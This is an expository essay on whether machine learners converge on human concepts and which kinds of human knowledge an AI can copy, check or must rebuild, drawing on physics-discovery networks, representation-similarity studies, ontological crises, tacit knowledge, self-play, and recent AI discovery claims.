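Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many copies of a neural network on the same mechanics problems, varying only the random numbers each copy started from. For each system, such as a mass on a spring, a copy learns a function S of the position x and the velocity y. A final layer predicts the acceleration by adding up 172 terms built from x, y and the derivatives of S, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. A copy that studies several systems uses the same final layer for all of them, so the layer works like a general theory of motion.

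Physicists have two well-known theories of this kind. The *Hamiltonian* is the sum of the kinetic and potential energy, and the *Lagrangian* is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Each comes with its own rule for calculating motion. Let S_x be the rate at which S changes with x, and S_yy its second derivative with respect to y. For a spring, in units that make all the constants 1, the two theories give

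Hamiltonian: S = y²/2 + x²/2, acceleration = −S_x = −x,

Lagrangian: S = y²/2 − x²/2, acceleration = S_x / S_yy = −x.

The predictions are identical, so no amount of data about springs could favour either theory.

The networks found many other ways to get the right answer. A copy trained on the spring ended with 42 terms of significant size, although −x alone would have been enough. When Fu and colleagues trained 50 copies separately on each system, the weights varied greatly with the starting numbers, even for a simple pendulum.

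Fu and colleagues still conclude that the copies agree. They reduced each copy's 172 terms to the one combination that varied most, and these combinations were strongly correlated across copies. But they report that for the simple systems this combination was mainly the true acceleration. Every accurate copy must get the acceleration right, so the correlation is good evidence that the copies make similar predictions but weak evidence that they share a theory.

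Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of the network, each starting from a different set of random numbers, and added harder systems one after another: a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring moving near the speed of light and two invented systems. They checked whether S was closer to the sum of the two energies (the Hamiltonian) or their difference (the Lagrangian). On the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 percent of the copies learned something closer to the Hamiltonian, but from the third system on, the balance shifted towards the Lagrangian. In a separate test on a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, the networks' terms matched the Lagrangian's with an R² of 0.97 and the Hamiltonian's with 0.73.

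The choice of inputs explains much of this shift. For the fast spring, with the speed of light set to 1, the true acceleration is

−x (1 − y²)^(3/2),

which is −0.65x at half the speed of light. The Lagrangian rule gives this, while the Hamiltonian rule, applied to position and velocity, still gives −x. Hamilton's theory isn't wrong, but it requires momentum instead of velocity, and the networks received velocity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out an accurate Hamiltonian. They propose letting networks choose their own coordinates, which would be a fairer test of whether they prefer one theory.

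### Variables found in a video

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that has to find its own variables. Its input is video, with each frame made up of 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each of 128 by 128 pixels. A network compresses two successive frames into a shorter list of numbers, which it uses to predict the next two frames.

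The program then counts neighbours among these lists to estimate how many variables the system really has. If the lists lie along a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in four dimensions it grows 16-fold. In general, the number within a small distance r is proportional to rᵏ, where k is the number of variables.

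Physicists describe a double pendulum with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each rod. Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that the program's estimate was 4.7 variables. Chen and colleagues round such estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the correct answer of 4, but it relies on physics that the program hadn't found. For flames in a fireplace, the program found 24 variables, and nobody knows the correct number.

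A second network compressed the description of the double pendulum to four variables. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the rods. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it again found four variables, but different ones.

Unfamiliar variables can describe familiar physics. For example, replacing the two angles with their sum and difference loses no information. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to recover the usual quantities from the program's four variables, using the true values for 30 percent of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for the angles, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. The program's variables therefore contained much of the information in the standard description, in a different form.

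Natural latents help to explain why the number of variables stayed the same while the variables themselves differed. For a pendulum with no friction, the present state is a natural latent between a film of the last second and a film of the next. Either film reveals the state, and once the state is known, the earlier film doesn't improve a forecast of the later one. The theorem then implies that two programs with complete and accurate descriptions could translate each other's variables, but it doesn't single out any particular set. Physicists prefer angles partly because they make the equations short and work for other pendulums, but a program trained to predict one video needed neither advantage.

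### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most networks are too large to compare variable by variable, so researchers compare which items each network treats as similar. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this method to support the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal descriptions approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of perfect forms.

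In one measure, Huh and colleagues gave 1,000 photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language network. For each photograph, they found the ten others that the vision network placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that the language network placed closest to that photograph's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten photographs. Two unrelated networks would share 10/999 of them on average, or about 1 percent. The overlap was larger for more capable networks, but the researchers noted that it reached only about 16 percent.

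Similarity scores can also rise with network size for reasons that have nothing to do with reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, larger networks use more numbers to describe each item, and having more numbers relative to the number of items increases the similarity that arises by chance. Second, larger networks have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which gives 16 times as many chances of a high score by luck.

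To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that the captions no longer matched the photographs, and measured the similarity score again. They then counted only the similarity above that level. The trend towards similar overall structure largely disappeared. Networks still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed. For example, two networks might both place a spaniel next to a retriever but differ in how similar they make a dog and a car.

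Later papers disagree about what to conclude. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of local and overall agreement differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), a network's ability is linked to its similarity to other networks only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours, and researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging on.

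*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection known as the disjunction problem. Two networks that group photographs of cows together may share a concept of cows, or both may rely on the grass in the photographs, and a similarity score can't distinguish these cases. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

Photographs and captions are also a poor test of whether learners agree independently, because both reflect human choices. Models of matter partly avoid this problem. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters and others as the positions of its atoms. The models' internal descriptions were significantly similar despite these differences.

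This is better evidence that the structure of the world produces the agreement, because human eyesight has little to do with where a molecule's atoms are. But people influenced these data too. Several of the databases used in the comparison contain energies that researchers calculated with density functional theory, so models trained on them could share the theory's errors.

### Human categories and those of language models

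*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the Platonic hypothesis to people. If brains and models both approach the same description of the world, whatever makes models more similar to each other should also make them match brain activity better. The paper's review of brain-scanning studies broadly supports this, but each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model can match the scan and still differ from the brain in many ways.

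In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models more directly with people, using data from classic 1970s studies in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The models grouped the items into broad categories much as people do, but their internal representations only weakly matched human judgements of how typical an item is, such as that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Some small, older models also matched the human categories better than much larger ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learners' concepts converge as they become more capable.

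Changde Du and colleagues found a closer match between models and people the same year. They repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. From these they calculated 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. Most were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's answers. The results may differ partly because Shani and colleagues looked inside the models, while Du and colleagues used the models' answers, and a model can learn from text which answers people give.

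Neither study could show that models would have found these categories on their own, because the models had learned from human writing. But for a designer who wants to give a language model a goal, where the model got a concept matters less than whether it will apply the concept as people do in new cases.

### A goal of making diamond

Wentworth is interested in shared concepts because people care about trees, cars and one another, and nobody could write down what they want in terms of quantum fields. If a machine's concept of a tree matches ours, its designers can refer to that concept; otherwise they have to find another way to specify what they mean.

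Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine's world model treats atoms as basic objects. The machine then learns better physics, in which an atom consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, and these are disturbances in quantum fields. Its new model makes better predictions but has no entry for "carbon atom", so the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

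de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. One way to avoid it is to define the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when its physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want to change the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that. A machine that had to keep a thermometer at 20 °C could heat the thermometer and leave the room cold.

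His own proposal is to map the new model onto the old one. Let U be the goal, a function that gives each state of the old model a value, and let φ be a map that turns each state s of the new model into a state of the old one. The machine can then value s at

U(φ(s)).

When a new state has no single counterpart among the old states, φ assigns probabilities to several of them, and the machine averages their values using those probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ, and a second map in the other direction, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

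He tested this on a machine whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The model is then corrected to five squares. The best map he found matched the new ends with the old ends, and the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third. The new middle square corresponded about equally to the old second and third squares. The machine therefore goes to the new right-hand end, which is what most people would want.

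A different goal would have caused more trouble. If the designers had wanted the machine on the second square from the left, the map would assign a value of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle square. The designers had no opinion about the middle square, because they didn't know it existed, so its value comes only from the map.

De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the machine's sensors stay the same. The corridor result was the best of ten searches, which settled on several different maps.

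### Mapping "diamond" and "consent"

The old concept of an ordinary diamond maps well onto the new physics. A carbon atom becomes a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it, and a bond becomes a particular arrangement of electrons. The crystal structure is also close to a natural latent. X-rays reveal the same structure in any two chips of one stone, and once the structure is known, the vibrations of atoms in one chip give almost no information about those in a distant chip. Old and new physics agree about what such stones do, so the theorem suggests that the concept should survive. Wentworth gives a similar example from history, when people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells and didn't decide that the things they had called trees were really something else.

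A few cases still need a decision. The new model has several kinds of carbon instead of one. Among them is carbon-14, and half the atoms in a crystal of it would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The designers never considered whether such a crystal should count, but they could settle the matter in a sentence, and little would go wrong if the machine guessed.

"Consent" is a much harder case. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation. The evidence of her consent is her signature on a form, what she told the surgeon, and how she talks about the operation a year later. If consent were a natural latent, any one of these would be enough to establish it. Her signature isn't enough, because she may have signed under pressure or without understanding the risks. Knowing whether she consented doesn't make the three pieces of evidence independent either, since fear of the surgeon could have influenced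 both what she signed and what she said.

Suppose a machine learns enough about people to predict that a patient will agree to surgery if told that 90 percent of patients survive, and refuse if told that 10 percent die. The old concept of consent assumed that an informed patient has an answer of her own. De Blanc's method would treat her, like the middle square of the corridor, as partly consenting and partly refusing, in whatever proportion best preserved the old model's predictions. But people use the concept to decide what a surgeon may do to her, and accurate predictions don't settle that.

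One of Wentworth's readers expected this kind of difference, reasoning that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice also depends on human social instincts, which have a long and partly accidental history. The reader also noted that a concept becomes useful for prediction once enough influential people act on it. Courts and hospitals act on consent, so a machine that works with patients would need to predict what these institutions will accept as consent, whether or not the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense. It would then understand established cases well but have much less guidance on new ones.

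People have often settled new cases by changing the concept. Another reader of Wentworth's post recalls that American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, that concept of property would have made every flight over someone's farm a trespass, so the law changed and owners lost the right to forbid such flights. A machine told to respect property could not have found that answer by mapping its new model of the world onto the old one, because the answer depended on how much people wanted to fly.

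## Which knowledge carries over and which must be rebuilt

Unlike the law on who owns the air above a farm, Pythagoras's theorem doesn't depend on what people want. It has held for everyone for more than two thousand years, and a machine can use it to measure a field. The three senses of "anthropocentric" partly explain this difference. Whether a machine can adopt a piece of knowledge also depends on four practical questions.

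Whether human knowledge carries over to a machine depends partly on whether anybody has recorded it, since a machine can copy only what people have put into text, numbers, pictures or film. It also depends on whether the knowledge relies on having a human body. Some bakers knead dough until it feels like an earlobe, and a machine that has never touched an earlobe can't use that test. It also matters whether a machine can check the knowledge easily without people, because then it can correct mistakes in the records and recover what they leave out. A computer can check in a moment whether 7,919 divides a large number, but it has to try a joke on somebody to find out whether it is funny.

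The remaining question is how fast the knowledge goes out of date. Suppose half the facts in a town directory change every h years. The share still correct after t years is then

2^(−t/h).

If h is four years, a two-year-old directory is 71 percent correct. If a plan relies on five unrelated entries, the chance that all five are correct is only 18 percent.

The answers show whether a machine can copy a piece of knowledge or has to rebuild it, but whether it needs that knowledge at all depends on the task.

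| Kind of knowledge | Written down? | Depends on a human body? | Cheap to check without people? | Goes out of date | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly all | No | Yes, once the proof is in a formal language | Never, if correct | Copy it; drop the branches its tasks don't use |
| Fundamental physics | Yes | No | Rarely, because the experiments need special equipment | Very slowly | Copy it; drop most of it for most tasks |
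| Measured constants and mid-level science | Mostly | Seldom | Often, with ordinary instruments | Slowly | Copy it and check samples |
| Practical techniques | Partly | Often | Often, if failures cost little | Over years, as tools and materials change | Copy the instructions; reconstruct the skill |
| Local facts | Partly | No | Usually, by looking | In anything from minutes to decades | Copy what is recent; reconstruct the rest; drop other places |
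| People, institutions and values | Partly | Partly, because people judge others by their own reactions | No | Biology hardly at all, laws and customs much faster | Copy the records; reconstruct the rest from people; drop it only for work that doesn't affect them |

### Mathematics and physics

In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from a model it had not made public. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), so OpenAI published answers to roughly one in eleven. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

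Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

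Small errors like this matter because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. If a proof has 200 steps and each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the proof has only an 82 percent chance of being right. Lean removes this problem, but somebody first has to translate the proof into Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had been translated. Somebody also has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the mathematicians asked about, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

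A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he thought only seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. The blogger thezvi argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that checking or evaluating a result is not always easier than producing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

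Mathematics therefore transfers very well, but the judgement of what matters in it transfers less well, because this judgement depends partly on human interests and mathematicians seldom write it down. Machines also rely on existing human mathematics. According to Scientific American, the key step in an earlier proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

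Fundamental physics is as easy to copy as mathematics but much harder to check. Physicists needed a particle accelerator 27 kilometres in circumference to find the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI would do better to accept their result than to repeat the experiment, and it could ignore the Higgs boson for most tasks.

Measured constants can be wrong, but they are easier to check. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was about 0.6 percent too low, mainly because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Physicists found the mistake about two decades later, after X-ray measurements gave a different charge. An AI that copied all the published values could look for such disagreements and then measure the viscosity itself.

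### Skills that nobody wrote down

Practical techniques are harder to copy. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher whose test Mokyr borrowed to tell facts from techniques, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". This *tacit knowledge* includes riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over at an angle θ can stay up by steering into a curve of radius r, where

tan θ = v² / (gr),

v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the same lean needs a curve four times as tight. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and that learning the rule wouldn't teach anybody to ride. But a machine that can measure its lean and adjust its steering many times a second can use the formula directly, so what is tacit for people need not be tacit for a machine.

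The sociologist Harry Collins found a different kind of tacit knowledge in laboratories. In the early 1970s he interviewed British physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

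Collins later gave an example of what the papers left out. The wires between a large capacitor and the laser's electrode had to be short. Their inductance L and the capacitance C determine how long the electrical discharge takes, which is proportional to

√(LC).

If the wires supply most of the inductance, making them four times as long roughly doubles the discharge time, and a slow discharge tends to turn into a spark that stops the laser from working. Some builders got the length right by copying a working laser before anyone knew that it mattered. A machine could find the right length by calculation or by trial, and could check the result by seeing whether the laser fires. But a failure doesn't show which detail is wrong, and ten unrecorded choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations to try.

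In another of Collins's cases, the missing technique depended on the experimenter's body. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and for about twenty years nobody in the West could repeat their result. A group in Glasgow did so in 1999, after the two groups had visited each other. The crystal hung from a thread that needed a very thin layer of grease, which one Russian physicist applied by running the thread along his nose. Some people's skin was too dry for this. A machine would need another source of grease and a way to tell when the layer was thin enough.

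Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could write down but haven't, such as the right length of wire, from knowledge that depends on the body and knowledge that depends on living in a society. Balancing on a bicycle depends on the body. Riding one through traffic also requires knowing what drivers in that city expect, which Collins thinks a machine can't learn unless it takes part in social life.

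Robots now learn many physical skills without anybody putting them into words. People steer a robot's arms through a task by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict the next movement from the camera pictures. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model, π*0.6, that improves further by practising. It starts from such demonstrations, then attempts the task itself while people step in to correct mistakes. A second network estimates how close each attempt is to success, so the robot can learn which movements helped. The company reported that this practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures on some of the hardest tasks, and that one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

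A humanoid robot can also learn from recordings of people's movements. The company Figure trained its robot partly on more than 1,000 hours of such data, and in January 2026 it showed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one run of about four minutes. This was the company's own demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the robot fails. But both systems suggest that machines learn physical skills through a mixture of copying and practice, and that they need less practice when their bodies resemble ours.

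### Go and chess from the rules alone

Board games are the clearest case of machines rebuilding human knowledge without copying it. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules and playing against itself. Its predecessors had started from records of human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to 1. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore about 1,600 possible continuations. This search gives improved probabilities, π(a). When the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the program adjusts the network to reduce

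(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

along with a small penalty for large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second teaches it to choose the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search in turn improves the network.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. During training, it rediscovered many standard sequences of human play and later came to prefer some new ones. It sometimes learned things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them quite late. A similar network that Silver and colleagues trained on expert games was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at winning.

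AlphaZero, which used the same method for chess, beat the leading program Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside its network. They tested whether a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce each concept, such as which side has more material or whether a king is in danger. Many concepts appeared during training, and piece values were among the earliest. Human players at first used mostly one opening move and later tried others, whereas AlphaZero started with all of them and narrowed its choice.

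Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that people don't have. They compared the network's internal activity in AlphaZero's chosen lines of play with its activity in worse ones to find directions that separated the two. They discarded directions that also described human games well, and those that didn't help a weaker network choose better moves. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was small and practice may account for some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what a machine discovers on its own.

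Knowledge rebuilt in this way can have gaps. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program that also learned by playing itself. Their program won more than 97 percent of games, often by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect. A good human amateur learned the method and beat KataGo with it too. Self-play had rarely produced such positions, so KataGo had not learned to handle them.

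### The era of experience

Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton think the success of self-play shows where AI in general is heading. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that human data limits machines because high-quality text is running out and because text can't contain what no person has discovered. A machine trained on the writings of 300 years ago, they say, would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to get any further.

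One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. This is good evidence for mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can immediately check whether a proof works.

The usual objection is that in board games the rules and rewards are supplied. AlphaGo Zero could simulate any move perfectly, and a few lines of code determined who had won. If each of its 4.9 million games had been a real experiment lasting an hour, one laboratory would have needed 560 years. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, partly answers the objection, because it learned to predict what mattered in a game without being given the rules, and matched AlphaZero. But it could still play as many games as needed, and it still received the result of each one.

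Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements, such as a patient's heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. A measurement can be a poor substitute for what people want, as with de Blanc's thermometer in a cold room, so they suggest that a machine should learn from users which measurements to pursue, and change them when users are dissatisfied. This makes the rewards easier to correct, but the machine still depends on human judgement, because even if it could learn about materials without human records, it would need people to tell it what the materials are for.

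In October 2025 Silver and colleagues published a learning rule that a machine had found by trial in many simulated environments. It outperformed rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. In early 2026 he left Google DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London company he founded to build machines that learn mainly from experience. It has reportedly raised more than a billion dollars. The Atari result supports his view where simulations are available. The investment shows that some people expect the method to work elsewhere, but nobody has yet demonstrated that it does.

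### A disputed enzyme

It can be hard to tell whether a machine has discovered something or taken it from people. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Reuters reported more cautiously that Claude had helped to make the discovery.

The scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual one. The pattern is similar to the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.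 Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing. His group had studied the system for four years and had shared its work with Claude, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Two mathematicians made a similar complaint about the model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Infobae reports that they accused the company of using their data and ideas to solve a famous problem about fluid flow, and that OpenAI denied it.

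Mestre was first, but that doesn't show that Claude copied him, since two groups searching the same kind of data for the same enzyme could find the same pattern. His use of Claude doesn't show it either, unless his conversations somehow reached the agents. Settling the matter would require examining what the model was trained on and what the agents could see.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposes a more general test: describing a known discovery as a puzzle without its usual terminology and asking a language model to solve it. A model that only remembers the terminology should fail, but one that recognises the problem could still pass from memory.

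Even if Claude found the pattern independently, it relied on human findings. Biologists had collected and sequenced the DNA, identified reverse transcriptase, and learned from CRISPR that repeats near a gene can be important. The dispute is only about whether the last step also came from people. A machine without any of these records would have had to start by collecting samples.

### Building and running a solar-cell factory

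Most large projects need all six kinds of knowledge in the table. Suppose a machine has to build and run a factory for silicon solar cells.

It can copy the mathematics and nearly all the physics. An electron in silicon needs 1.12 electronvolts of energy to break free and carry current, and the longest wavelength of light that supplies this much is

λ = hc / E ≈ 1,240 / 1.12 ≈ 1,110 nanometres,

where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Light of longer wavelengths is mostly wasted. Together with other losses, this limits an ordinary silicon cell to an efficiency of about 29 percent, so the machine knows not to spend years trying to reach 40. The figure of 1.12 comes from measurement, and the machine can use it without any quantum field theory.

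Bare silicon reflects about 35 percent of orange light, so manufacturers coat it with silicon nitride. Reflections from the top and bottom of the coating cancel out when its thickness is

d = λ / (4n),

where n is the coating's refractive index, which is about 2. For a wavelength of 600 nanometres, d is 75 nanometres. The machine can take this straight from a textbook.

An AI can't get the best furnace settings for making solar cells from a textbook. Manufacturers print lines of silver paste on each cell, then heat the cell for a few seconds so that the silver makes contact with the silicon. A furnace that is too cool leaves a poor contact, and one that is too hot damages the cell. The best temperature depends on the paste, the coating and the furnace, and experienced engineers may never have written down how they find it.

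Fortunately a flash of light is enough to measure a finished cell's efficiency. Suppose that cells made in the same way vary by σ = 0.15 percentage points, and the machine wants to detect an improvement of Δ = 0.05 points. For the improvement to be three times its standard error, each of two settings needs

18 σ² / Δ² = 162 cells.

A line that makes 5,000 cells an hour would produce all 324 in about four minutes. The machine could therefore rebuild this part of the engineers' skill in days and might surpass them.

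An advanced AI can't quickly find out whether solar panels will last 25 years. A standard test keeps them at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but some faults appear only outdoors. Researchers followed the panels of one plant in Lugano, Switzerland, for more than 35 years after it opened in 1982. However intelligent the AI is, it couldn't repeat that study in less time, so the old records are very valuable to it.

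Local facts need constant updating. The price of silver changes by the minute, import duties can change overnight, and the water supply may be harder in summer. Sensors and current reports can provide most of these facts, and the machine can ignore those about places where it does no business.

If robots do all the work, the machine doesn't need what managers know about shifts, canteens and comfortable chairs. But it still has to get a building permit, sign contracts and persuade customers to buy. The factory also uses silane, a gas that can catch fire on contact with air. The machine can use physics to predict how far a fire would spread, but not how much risk the neighbours will accept or whether they will believe its assurances, so it would have to ask them.

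### Can a machine do without knowledge of people?

The factory example supports the claim that knowledge of people is the most anthropocentric kind and among the hardest to do without. This knowledge is anthropocentric in all three senses. The reason for the claim is that a machine can recover lost knowledge about people only by observing them, whereas it can recover a lost furnace setting from the furnace.

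Some knowledge about people has other sources, though. A machine could learn a good deal about human circulation from pigs' hearts, because they are similar to ours. It could also work out by reasoning that buyers with limited money tend to buy less of something when its price goes up, and this would apply to many other kinds of agent.

Conventions are different because they have to be learned from people or from what people leave behind. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided that everybody does the same. A machine that understood this still couldn't calculate which side people use in London. It would have to watch the traffic or find evidence such as road markings. The same is true of the meanings of most words and of what counts as a signature. Even a complete physical description of London would not remove the need for observation, because making one would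 mean observing the people there.

The records of human behavior available to a language model contain an enormous amount of observation, but they are less reliable than records in physics. In 2015 a group of 270 researchers published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. To learn which findings to trust, an AI would need more volunteers, who would still respond at human speed.

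Values may be hard to recover even with unlimited observation. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered a machine that tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. It has to explain the behaviour as a combination of a goal and a way of choosing actions. But a person who always picks the best action for a goal behaves exactly like one who always picks the worst action for the opposite goal. Someone who loses every game of chess, for example, may be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to find the right one.

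People usually manage, because they assume that others are broadly like themselves. A machine can copy that assumption from human writing, or its designers can build it in. Asking the chess player would also help, but the machine would still have to assume the player wants to tell the truth.

How much of this knowledge a machine needs depends on its work. The asteroid-mining probe could drop nearly all of it if it worked only for other machines. But if people sent the probe, somebody has to decide which asteroids those people would rather leave alone, and the probe can't learn that by studying the asteroids.
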